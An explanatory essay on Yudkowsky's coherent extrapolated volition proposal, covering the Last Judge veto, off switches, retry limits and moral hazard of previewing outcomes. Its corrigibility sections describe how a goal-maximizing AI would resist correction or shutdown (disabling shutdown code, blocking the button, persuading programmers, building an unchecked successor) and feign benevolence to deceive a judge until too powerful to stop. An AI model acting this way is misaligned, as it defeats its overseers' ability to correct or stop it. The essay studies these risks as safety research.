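# Last-judge vetoes and override switches for a sovereign AI that is launched once

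## A sovereign AI launched once

A sovereign AI is an AI that acts in the world to pursue long-range goals without waiting for orders. In the early 2000s a few researchers began to plan for a superintelligent one, far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. In the best-known plan, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the programmers would start the system once, irreversibly, and it would then act on its own calculation of what humanity wants.

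Yudkowsky and later writers looked for ways to make that step less frightening. Some proposed a last human veto on the launch, and others worked on a switch to let people stop or correct the system once it was running. Both are harder than they sound because of the kind of machine they would have to restrain.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The term "sovereign" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AIs into "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, defines them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-term. It need not be very powerful. According to the reading group's notes, even an AI that worked in an office and never took over the world would count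 as a sovereign. Yudkowsky's plan concerned a sovereign powerful enough to take over the world.

The castes can bring about much the same things, because each can imitate the others. A genie whose owner only asks it questions is in practice an oracle, and an oracle can give instructions for anything a genie would do. They differ in how much say people keep. With an oracle, somebody has to read the answer and decide whether to act on it. A genie stops after each job. With a sovereign, people have their say before the launch, and afterwards only if the designers have found a way to preserve it.

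Close supervision has drawbacks too. *Superintelligence 15* points out that if a person has to approve every step, the machine may be too slow to compete with less supervised rivals. With oracles and genies, a great deal also depends on who gives the orders. A sovereign could in principle serve everyone without favoring its makers, which was a large part of its appeal to people who worried about who would own the first superintelligence.

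### Why there would be only one launch

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design an even better machine, which could do the same, and Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the idea from Good to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky's "default scenario" at the time was that the first AI able to rewrite itself would gain, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. How much of that power it would use, and for what, remained open.

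In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) leaned towards expecting an AI's intelligence to rise quickly, though they granted that the rate was hard to estimate and that progress might slow once the easy improvements had run out. They saw software as the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there could be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. Such a program might reach superintelligence before anyone had worked out adequate safety measures.

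The early planners thought that a machine that had surpassed its makers would not, by default, let them correct it. Their reasoning relied on the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the AI tries to make as high as it can. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk, takes this idea from economics and applies it to a machine that plays both chess and checkers and must weigh one game against the other.

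*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) considers what happens when someone tries to add checkers to the goals of a robot that plays only chess. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot's utility is the number of chess games it plays, and it expects to play 1,000 more. Its owner proposes a new function that counts both games equally, under which the robot would play 500 games of chess and 800 of checkers. The new function gives that future a score of 1,300, compared with 1,000 for a future of only chess. But the robot will resist the change, because it has to evaluate it beforehand with its current function, which gives the mixed future a score of only 500.

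Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper named after the property of accepting correction, put the point generally. Take an agent that maximizes the expected value of a function U, and suppose its programmers want to replace U with some other function V. The agent rates the replacement by U, and in most cases

E[U | keep U] > E[U | switch to V],

where E stands for the expected value. It makes no difference if the agent is clever enough to work out that its programmers meant V all along. That discovery is a fact about the programmers, and U gives it no weight. If anything it makes matters worse, since an agent that knows what its makers intended also knows what they would have to believe in order to leave it alone.

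In exceptional cases, a system might accept changes to its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* mentions a system so poor that it would accept payment for altering its goals, and a defeated military system that would rather keep part of its original goals than be destroyed. In both cases someone else has more power than the system, but the programmers of a superintelligence would not have that advantage.

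So at some point during development, the goal stops being easy to correct. *Creating Friendly AI*, an early text on the design of such systems, says that certain safeguards become necessary at this point, when the AI has the internal capability to resist changes to its top-level goals. The AI systems of 2015 had not reached it. Soares and colleagues noted that anyone who found a bug in one could simply stop and modify it.

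The argument assumes that a superintelligence would maximize a utility function. Burden observes that humans, the most generally intelligent species so far, do not obviously choose their actions that way, and leaves open whether a superintelligence would have to. If it need not, a launch may be less final than the early planners supposed. But they also had a reason to want finality. The Singularity Institute hoped to build what it called "Friendly AI", an AI whose benevolent motivations stay stable while it improves itself. A good goal has to survive perhaps a million changes to the code, and whatever protects it through those changes will protect a slightly wrong goal just as well.

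### Fred and the two boxes

Programmers must decide what to put into a machine whose goal they may never get to change. Yudkowsky says he first asked what would happen if they failed to get it right on the first try. He then thought that a self-modifying maximizer with a constant utility function wouldn't let anyone tamper with it.

This ruled out a short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, which Yudkowsky pictures as the terms of a long sum, U1 to U245. A list of ten commandments might at best transfer rough copies of the first ten, and the rest would be left out. Moral views also change over time, in ways that people afterwards regard as progress. Yudkowsky and colleagues remark that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

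Yudkowsky's alternative starts from an example with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, which he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was.

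Extrapolation means computing what a person would want after specified improvements in knowledge, reasoning and self-understanding. In the example of the boxes, the result is only a short step from what Fred says he wants. Yudkowsky also gives an example with a longer step. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person free of it. That person would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

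The further extrapolation goes, the less the person may recognize the result. Yudkowsky calls this "distance" and measures it by how hard it would be to explain a volition to its present-day owner. Fred would accept box B at once. He would accept some conclusions only after a long education, and he would find the most distant volitions incomprehensible. Two other warning signs are "spread", which is high when the answer depends on things nobody can predict, and "muddle", which is high when a person's wishes contradict one another.

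Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies all this to everyone alive. The AI should do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In an example from Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly all extrapolated people might object to a future in which an AI makes them into paperclips, but never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. The 2004 essay also weighs preferences by strength and clarity, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity may outweigh a slight, muddled preference of 60%.

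A person's volition can't be measured directly, so the programmers have to write a procedure that infers it from what the AI knows about people, perhaps including a full readout of their brain states. Yudkowsky calls such a procedure a dynamic. The programmers write the initial dynamic, which need not be permanent. Yudkowsky hoped to make it just good enough to determine what procedure humanity would prefer. It could then rewrite itself or be replaced by something that extrapolates no volitions at all.

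This was how Yudkowsky dealt with goal preservation. The system keeps its goal, as a maximizer does, but that goal is to defer to humanity on every question, including whether the goal is right. If people's extrapolated volitions opposed the project, the system would replace itself with something they did want or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky therefore saw no need for a separate escape clause. However, this built-in exit could fail, because the procedure that determines whether humanity wants out may itself have gone wrong.

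### Two failures and two checks

A program called a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" may not actually extrapolate anyone's volition. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that puts a potted plant in Fred's place and reads Fred's wishes from the waving of the leaves. That would be an execution failure, in which the AI does not do what its design says, because the code computes something other than Fred's volition. Arbital describes a worse case, in which well-meaning programmers try to build CEV, but the code behaves in an unforeseen way once a superintelligence runs it, and their world is turned into paperclips.

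In a design failure, the AI follows its design exactly and the result is bad. Yudkowsky says such a dynamic "works as designed, but not as planned". His example is the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress, but take away human liberty. Their makers solved the technical problem but gave the robots the wrong goal.

Engineers have better tools against execution failures than against design failures. Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could tell from its code whether it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might confirm that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Such an inspection will miss a design failure, because the code correctly implements the design. To catch one, somebody has to examine the outcome the code would produce. This is the best argument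 for adding a last check on the outcome to the earlier checks on the program. A last check might also catch an execution failure that the earlier ones missed.

A veto comes before the launch. The system forecasts what its launch would lead to, and someone reviews the forecast and may forbid the launch. The Last Judge of the 2004 essay, who answers only yes or no, holds a veto. If the veto works, a refusal leaves the world as it was. An override comes after the launch, when the system has begun to act and people try to stop or correct it. They can judge by what has happened, while the holder of a veto has only a forecast, which may come from the system under examination.

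But an override has to work on a machine that may by then be far stronger than the people using it, and that has the same reason as the chess robot to stop them. Soares and colleagues suggest that it could, for example, disable the shutdown code, keep people away from the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a second machine without a button. Arbital now advises projects to begin with a task AI, which carries out limited jobs that people choose, and to leave CEV for a later machine. That postpones the launch of a sovereign, but whoever attempts one will still have to decide how to check it.

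It is unclear how much a veto or an override is worth against a system that can predict how people will use it. A fuse works partly because electricity can't anticipate it, but a superintelligence could predict very well what a judge or the person at the switch would do. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it had become powerful, because being destroyed would end its work. Such a system would show the judge nothing to object to, and after the launch it would give nobody a reason to use the switch until the switch could no longer stop it.

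## The Last Judge in the 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky announced his essay in June 2004 under its first title, *Collective Volition*. In the notice, *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), he joked that if nobody objected before the Singularity, the expected arrival of superintelligence, he would assume the whole human species approved. The essay itself makes a more serious provision for objections, in which, before the launch, one person might look at what the AI was about to do and could veto it.

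### One look and one bit

The Last Judge appears in a short passage about a system that works as its programmers designed it and harms people anyway. Yudkowsky wonders whether programmers could ever trust their initial dynamic enough to start it without seeing where it leads. He suggests that perhaps they should peek at the extrapolated outcome, or appoint a Last Judge to peek for them. The judge would be someone "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness" and would return a single bit of information.

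Including details from elsewhere in the essay, the procedure is roughly as follows. The programmers build the AI and give it the initial dynamic. The AI works out what humanity's extrapolated volition would choose and what would follow, but does not act until the judge has looked at the result. If the judge returns a 1, the AI starts irrevocably. If the judge returns a 0, the programmers dissolve it and may try another definition of volition, though Yudkowsky would allow them only about three tries.

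Yudkowsky doesn't say who would choose the judge, how anyone would present the future of billions of people to one person, or what should count as a reason to refuse. He also isn't sure that there should be a judge. He expects the finished theory of Friendly AI to settle which checks a launch needs, which may or may not include a human look at the outcome. He adds that the problem deserves its own essay, which he may not have time to write.

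His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. Before a launch, the AI must therefore prove significantly better than its programmers at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. An AI that has passed this test is presumably a better inspector than the judge too, but the judge can still help by catching faults the AI misses. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI overlooks one serious fault in 100 and the judge overlooks one in two. If their oversights are independent, only one fault in 200 gets past both. If the judge overlooks everything the AI overlooks, the figure stays at one in 100.

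Yudkowsky says that a Last Judge would be "nontrivial to set up safely", and he hints that the reason is temptation. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are programming a superintelligence, have the skill to succeed and are afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them to put a lot of safeguards around their judge, because they might meddle with the program if they discovered that extrapolated humanity ends up atheist. He would rather they went on picturing the triumph of Islam. The same risk applies to any programmers with convictions, because a judge who tells them what the future holds gives them the information they need to change it to suit their own wishes.

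Arbital treats this as a moral hazard and uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they peeked at the output of their own CEV, they would be horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in combat, and they might overrule it. But they could not notice a malfunction if they virtuously refused to look.

Michael Wilson took part in the early discussions of the essay on the SL4 mailing list. In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that the AI would probably need many trial runs and a lot of feedback, and that the programmers could not avoid glimpsing a range of possible futures. If he was right, the programmers would have looked many times before the judge did, and would have been tempted to meddle long before there was a judge.

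### America in 1800

After raising the idea of a final look, Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others would be appalled that federal law had forced a few people's opinion about the humanity of black people on every state. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He also doubts that Americans in 1800 would have approved of *The Matrix* or the dancers on MTV.

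His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Some features of America in 2000 would have horrified people in 1800.
2. Some of those features are improvements, so the horror would have been a bad reason to prevent them.
3. A good future with superintelligence would differ from the present at least as much as 2000 differed from 1800.
4. Some improvements in that future would therefore horrify people today.
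5. So a judge's horror does not, by itself, show that a future is bad.

The first step is hard to dispute. For the third, Yudkowsky points out that everyone in 1800 and in 2000 was human, which may not be true after the Singularity. He calls the horror "guaranteed", because things will get better. That seems too strong, since a humanity with superintelligent help might choose to change slowly, as he himself advises. But even then, a Last Judge would see two centuries of new customs all at once, without the chance to get used to them one at a time as people living through them would.

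The second step is the contentious one because it sides with the people of 2000. A commenter on the post *Utopian hope versus reality* imagines how a man from an earlier century would see the modern world. The man might like the reading and the shows at home, but the commenter challenges readers to name one change in norms that he would approve of. Modern people might seem to him like warm, healthy paperclip maximizers, since his own values would be practically extinct. The commenter also doubts that knowing more about nature would have led the man to modern views, because morals have changed in recent centuries so largely through peculiar historical forces.

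Yudkowsky's theory offers a way to tell moral progress from drift. According to Arbital, a change in moral beliefs is progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. By that standard, some of the changes since 1800 may be progress and some may be drift. A judge who saw only the final state of the world could not tell which were which, because that depends on how people came to hold their new views.

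It would be a mistake to conclude that horror counts for nothing. How much it counts depends on how often good futures are horrifying too. In terms of probability,

odds that the future is bad, given horror = prior odds × P(horror | bad) / P(horror | good).

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the future is bad, and that 99% of bad futures and 90% of good ones would horrify the judge. Being horrified then raises the judge's estimate only to about 22%. If just half of the good futures were horrifying, the estimate would rise to 33%. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if practically every good future is horrifying, so it matters whether "guaranteed" is an exaggeration.

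Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), this time with Benjamin Franklin as the visitor from the past. He did not treat shock as a good sign either, and called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs. He wrote that most possible changes make things worse and that only a few discomforts come from things getting better.

He also remarked that bad futures would probably be "just blank". If the AI has turned the solar system into paperclips, nobody is left whose customs a judge could be narrow-minded about, so the argument from 1800 gives no reason to hesitate over a veto. The argument applies to futures that still have people in them, living in ways that a judge might reasonably find repellent. The 2004 essay lists some possible shocks: people may have abandoned private property, rape may be legal, or everyone may have been "uploaded",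 their minds transferred to computers, whether they liked it or not. Yudkowsky does not say he hopes for any of these. Still, a judge who let all of them through for fear of resembling a slaveholder would not be much of a safeguard.

### Infants and bereaved parents

The essay's hardest case for a judge comes from a suggestion that the AI should give each individual what that individual would want, instead of looking for agreement among everyone. This is a problem for infants, because a six-month-old has no plan to become an adult human. That idea comes from the child's genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated infants strictly from their own minds might therefore turn them into what Yudkowsky calls "super-infants", very capable beings who never grow into people.

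This looks to Yudkowsky like following a philosophy off a cliff, but he concedes that the thirty-second century might disagree. By then there may be far stranger minds than super-infants, and people may ask what right anyone has to judge an infant's choice. His design leaves the question to humanity's extrapolated volition, which might conceivably decide in favor of the super-infants. The Last Judge would then see the weeping parents, read the "sage justifications in moral philosophy" and have to decide whether to shut down the AI.

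Unlike the horrified people in the 1800 example, who are outsiders, the grieving parents live in the future under review. This difference doesn't justify a rule that the judge should ignore personal shock and refuse only if the inhabitants are suffering. Abolition made slaveholders miserable, and their misery was no argument for slavery. The parents' grief gives the judge a reason to investigate, and the decision then depends on whether the justification is good.

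Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world over to a volition that present-day people find incomprehensible, but he would want there to be a comprehensible reason. A judge could apply the same standard. The super-infants might be acceptable if the judge could follow the whole argument for them and found that it answered the parents' complaint. If the argument depended on an insight that nobody today could grasp, the judge might refuse. This is a better test than horror, because an open-minded person in 1800 could have understood the case against slavery, and some people did. But it assumes that the judge can tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, which would be hard if a superintelligence had written it.

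Yudkowsky doesn't say what the judge should do. He doesn't expect the case to arise, but admits that his confidence is exactly proportional to how much he dislikes the idea. He says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right. So even if everything worked, he would expect to disagree with extrapolated humanity about something, and a judge should expect the same. One objectionable feature can't be enough for a refusal, because then no future would pass. But the judge can't return the infants to their parents and keep the rest of the future.

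### Off switches and steering wheels

That limitation is deliberate. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", Yudkowsky writes. The programmers need not launch a CEV they want no part in. They can decide to dissolve the AI themselves, put the decision to a team vote or leave it to a Last Judge. They may not tinker with a CEV while it is running, because anyone who adjusts the result to suit their own preferences is taking over the world.

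Yudkowsky argues for this rule partly through the example of the al-Qaeda programmers. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that works even for someone whose deepest beliefs are mistaken, and they should take it themselves in case theirs are. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky would give the al-Qaeda programmers the same advice. The arrangement would fail if either side kept the power to make corrections afterwards, because each accepts it only on the understanding that the other won't make any.

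Christian Rovner, a correspondent, worried that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that the most one could do was "appoint a Last Judge with an off switch". In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he applied the same restriction to his own strong individualism. He hoped that a superintelligence would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background, but the restriction meant he could not program that in.

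A Last Judge could easily be tempted to steer the outcome. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described such a situation in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005). Suppose that minds, as they grow wiser, settle into one of a few outlooks, and that a person's surroundings largely determine which one. Goertzel was uncomfortable with just choosing the most common outlook. A Last Judge might prefer to divide the universe among the outlooks, giving each a share of resources in proportion to how likely a random mind is to end up with it. But perhaps none of the outlooks would want that, or only the judge's own would, and it might have just 3.2% of the weight.

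Goertzel was not satisfied with an off switch either, because he thought matters were "subtler than yea-or-nay". He suggested that humanity as a whole should study the result of the first extrapolation. A second extrapolation would start from the people who had studied it, and the process would repeat until successive results more or less agreed. This would give everyone some influence without letting a single judge steer the outcome, but it would also show the results to everyone, including people with an interest in changing them. Goertzel proposed this mainly for amusement, and thought that accurate extrapolators would be far harder to build than superhuman AI.

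Despite its name, the off switch in the 2004 essay is a veto, not an override. Yudkowsky thinks someone must eventually make the last decision, and the AI then starts irrevocably. From then on, the programmers have no special role, and their volitions count no more than anyone else's. A switch that still worked after launch would give them a special vote, since they could threaten to end any future they disliked.

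Before that moment, according to Yudkowsky, anyone in charge can say no and "humanity will be no worse off than before". Bill Hibbard, a critic of the Singularity Institute's plans, gave a reason to doubt this in his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He thought the extrapolation would probably fail to converge on a single answer, so the project would stop safely. But stopping would not prevent other people from building a superintelligence by other methods. Yudkowsky strengthens the objection when he writes that growing computing power makes it ever easier for careless people to build a deadly AI. A refusal leaves the world otherwise unchanged but uses up time in which someone else could build one. A judge who knows that a more careless project is close behind may therefore approve a future that would otherwise be unacceptable.

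### Stops inside the design

Yudkowsky also describes ways for the system to stop itself, so the Last Judge would not be the only safeguard against a bad extrapolation. One is the escape hatch built into the system's goal of deferring to humanity. The system would look for objections that people have not yet made, and Yudkowsky writes that "If we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If people, once they understood the project, would not want a machine without a soul to predict them, the system would discover this and stop, even though nobody had written a rule about souls.

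A young AI must also stop if it finds people too hard to extrapolate. Spread and muddle in their volitions both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos, and when there is too much of it, the AI must not guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the whole attempt should fail "visibly and safely".

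Yudkowsky thinks an AI might be able to act on imperfect predictions, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition. If the range ran from 10% to 90%, the AI would know very little about what people wanted, and it ought to stop. Arbital adds that a lack of agreement can be a sign of error. If the calculation finds no shared wish even to avoid being turned into paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition.

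Yudkowsky also wanted the system to accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". In his example, humanity's distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The same caution might have protected the infants, since an AI would need much more agreement to divert them from growing up than to leave them alone. But in the same essay he came to think that these rules might not belong in the initial dynamic. Requiring near-unanimous support for every large change also makes it hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

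These stops should catch cases where people would reject the project on reflection, where humanity doesn't agree on anything, or where minds are too complicated to predict. The system might also repair modest errors in its own procedure by working out what procedure people would prefer. But the stops and the repairs all rely on the extrapolation.

### When the extrapolation itself is wrong

The program that puts a potted plant in Fred's place and reads his wishes from the leaves may check whether Fred wants it to continue before it acts, but it will run that check on the plant. If the leaves wave steadily westward and don't contradict themselves, the program will measure no spread and no muddle, and so will treat Fred's volition as remarkably clear.

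Self-correction doesn't help much here. Call the initial dynamic D₀. It works out which procedure people would prefer and replaces itself with that procedure, D₁, which does the same, and so on:

D₀ → D₁ → D₂ → … → D*,

where D* is a procedure that recommends itself. This shows that D* is consistent. It doesn't show that D* has anything to do with what people want, because every step used the answer from the step before. Yudkowsky recognized that different starting points might lead to different endpoints, each of them the best by its own criterion. He didn't mind, as long as humanity ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But D* can only apply its own criterion of niceness, so somebody else would have to check.

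A superintelligence might not notice such a blunder, and a message that Yudkowsky sent to the SL4 list in June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition*, helps explain why. He rejected the picture of an independent AI that consults humanity's volition and tries to satisfy it. Instead, the AI would regard its own decision-making as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide. This would give it a reason to make the approximation more accurate, but if the programmers had defined the target wrongly, greater accuracy would only make matters worse.

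Thomas Cederborg makes a similar point in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. The extrapolation procedure determines the AI's goal, so relying on the AI to notice that the procedure is wrong means relying on it to notice that its own goal is wrong. The AI may fully understand the programmers' mistake and still see no problem. Cederborg adds that a further check can miss the fault if it depends on the same mistaken assumption, a particular danger when the judge is also a product of extrapolation.

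An ordinary human judge is different because the judge's opinions don't come out of the calculation. If the program's output was that humanity's deepest wish is to sway gently towards the west, almost anyone could return a 0, even without great wisdom or knowledge of AI.

Other faults would be much harder to see. Wilson worried that extrapolation might extinguish something people would value if they knew about it, and that the present person couldn't recognize the loss in advance and the extrapolated person wouldn't report it. He was thinking of conscious experience, which a mind that kept making itself more efficient might eventually remove. He wanted the AI running the process to act as a neutral party and detect such losses, but on Yudkowsky's account the AI has no neutral position from which to do so. The judge does have one, but might see a world of busy, articulate beings who said they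 were happy and be unable to tell whether any of them felt anything.

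## A yes-or-no answer and a limited number of tries

A Last Judge may see a whole future, but the programmers learn only whether the answer was a 1 or a 0. Yudkowsky also limits how often they may come back with a new design after a 0. A judge who can't explain a refusal can't help anyone fix the fault, and a team that stops after three attempts may abandon a plan whose fourth version would have worked. The reason for both limits is that every extra word from the judge, and every extra attempt, gives the programmers more say over the future than other people have.

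### The Greeks look, or refuse to look

The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example can fail in two ways. They may program their CEV correctly but veto the result because it lacks glorious deaths in combat, in which case they might as well have programmed in their own values from the start. Or the code may have a hidden fault and they refuse to check the result, so the AI turns their world into paperclips, which a single look might have prevented.

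The Greeks can't know beforehand whether their code works. Looking at the output may be their last chance to catch a failure, but if the code works, looking can only tempt them. Arbital calls this a trade-off between safety and moral hazard. The trade-off is harder for programmers who want to debug from the output, because they need to see it in detail and probably more than once.

*Superintelligence 25*, a later instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, considers the trade-off very lopsided. Bostrom had suggested that an oracle could describe in advance what a sovereign would do, which might prevent a catastrophe but might also make the project's sponsors less willing to defer to something like CEV. The notes reply that people who see a substantial chance of destroying the world will not give up an effective check just because the sponsors might demand "some more pie for themselves".

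That is hard to dispute if the choice is between extinction and a slightly greedier future. But besides taking pie, the Greeks would have imposed their idea of a good death on everyone born after them. A preview can also do harm before anyone overrules anything, because people find it easier to agree on a procedure when they don't know its result. Arbital imagines two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither wants a compromise figure. They could still agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. This is easier if the AI hasn't produced an answer yet or doesn't tell them what it is, because seeing the answer would give one of them a reason to back out.

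*Superintelligence 25* suggests replacing some of this lost ignorance with deliberate randomness. For instance, the preview might shuffle people's places in the future, so that the sponsors could see how people lived without knowing which life was theirs. That might restrain sponsors who wanted a larger share, but it would not have helped with the Greeks, who objected to the whole way of life.

### The sealed room

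Arbital suggests letting one person, the judge, examine the output and keeping it from everyone else. The judge gives the mechanism a 1 to proceed or a 0 to stop. After a 0, no other information may reach the programmers. Arbital illustrates how strict this rule is with a hypothetical volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

The room lets the judge detect a disaster without letting anyone steer the outcome. A Greek judge who sees paperclips can veto the launch. The same judge could also veto a peaceful future, which would be a great loss, but couldn't tell the programmers to put the combat back, because they learn only that one person refused one design.

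The room also gives the programmers some protection from the effects of what the judge sees. Arbital warns that a simulated future might contain things that hack the mind of anyone who looks at them. A judge whose mind had been hacked could not carry a message out to the programmers or talk them into anything. But the judge could still return a 1, and that answer alone would let a dangerous system through.

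The explosives give the judge a strong personal reason to say yes. A volunteer might be willing to die to prevent a future that would kill everyone, but hesitate to die to prevent one that was only doubtful. Lifelong isolation would be kinder, but it would still penalize the judge for saying no, and it would have to stay secure for decades.

It is also easy to reveal more than one bit by accident. If the programmers can tell which of eight lengths of time the judge took, a refusal may give them up to three extra bits. A 0 after ten seconds suggests paperclips, while one after a month suggests something more like the bereaved parents of the super-infants. To prevent this, the mechanism could release every answer at a fixed time.

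If the room works, the programmers learn very little from a refusal. They can't tell whether the extrapolation was broken or the judge was squeamish. Even if they had narrowed the fault down to 1,000 equally likely places, they would need about ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find it. A Last Judge is therefore no use for debugging, which the programmers have to finish before they ask for a verdict.

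### Three tries and 1.6 bits

After a refusal, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another definition of volition. They might extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. A reasonable person could defend any of these, so programmers who tried enough of them might find one that suited them especially well, which he calls gerrymandering.

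He measures it in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and two bits are enough for four. In general,

bits of influence = log₂(number of designs to choose from).

Three tries therefore give the programmers about 1.6 bits, and sixteen give them 4. He would allow "at least three", partly because three is the traditional number of wishes, but says the programmers should be extremely reluctant to use sixteen.

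Suppose the programmers secretly want to use these bits to give the future some feature, such as the triumph of their religion, and each reasonable design has a 1% chance of producing it. The chance that at least one of n independent designs does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is at most n%. It is about 3% for three designs and 15% for sixteen. Programmers who could give 20 yes-or-no instructions of their own would have far more power, because 20 bits can pick out one future from about a million.

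The logarithm gives an upper limit, and the average effect is smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) studies a similar choice, in which someone draws n answers from a language model and keeps the best. It measures how far this moves the distribution of answers by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and proves that

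divergence ≤ ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

In bits, that is at most 0.6 for three answers and 2.6 for sixteen. The same limits would apply to programmers who drew their designs independently and kept their favorite.

Counting designs can also exaggerate the programmers' influence. Yudkowsky would let the system search for a definition of volition on which humanity's wishes agree, varying how far it extrapolates and choosing between two orders of evaluation. If it tried ten extrapolation distances with each order, it would be choosing among 20 definitions, or 4.3 bits. He doesn't regard this as gerrymandering, provided that the search is small, looks only for agreement, settles for a result that is good enough and never forces agreement where there is none. He also wants a Last Judge to check that the answer makes sense. The programmers' tastes would not affect this search, but they could easily affect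 which design the programmers tried after a refusal.

### More tries, more launches

Gerrymandering is a danger when the programmers have something to gain. But even honest programmers who keep submitting new designs may eventually get a bad one approved, because the judge makes mistakes.

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk grows. Suppose each design has a 20% chance of being good, and the judge passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. On any one try, the chance of launching a good design is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance of launching a bad one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and in the remaining 0.74 the judge refuses. If the programmers may make up to n independent tries and stop at the first yes,

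P(bad launch) = 0.08 × (1 + 0.74 + 0.74² + … + 0.74ⁿ⁻¹).

| Tries allowed | Bits of influence | Good design launched | Bad design launched | Nothing launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| up to 3 | 1.6 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| up to 16 | 4 | 69% | 31% | under 1% |

Allowing sixteen tries instead of one almost quadruples both the chance of a bad launch and the chance of a good one. Whenever the judge approves a design, the chance that it is good is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, regardless of how many designs the judge refused before.

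*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses the same reasoning to defend tests that developers save for the end of training. In its example, only 10% of AIs are aligned, meaning they have the goals their makers intended, and a test passes 90% of those and 10% of the others. Developers who discard every failure and start again from a randomly chosen idea will end up with an aligned AI half the time. The post compares them to Alice, who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and asks passers-by to translate a sentence. Most of those who can translate it do speak French. Bob instead puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to respond gets a chatbot to translate it.

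If the programmers are like Alice, it is hard to see why Yudkowsky should stop them at three tries. Each attempt has the same odds, 9 to 4 in favor of a good launch, so if the first was worth the risk, the sixteenth is too. Someone who thinks a bad launch is more than 2.25 times as bad as a good launch is good shouldn't accept even the first attempt, and needs a better judge. The argument for a low limit therefore has to be that the odds don't stay the same across real attempts.

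### When a refusal is bad news about the next design

One difference is that the same people, with the same ideas, write all the designs. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about Alice and Bob, calls the assumption of independent tries very unrealistic. If one design fails a reliable test, the developers should also have less confidence in the next one and in their own ability to do this kind of work.

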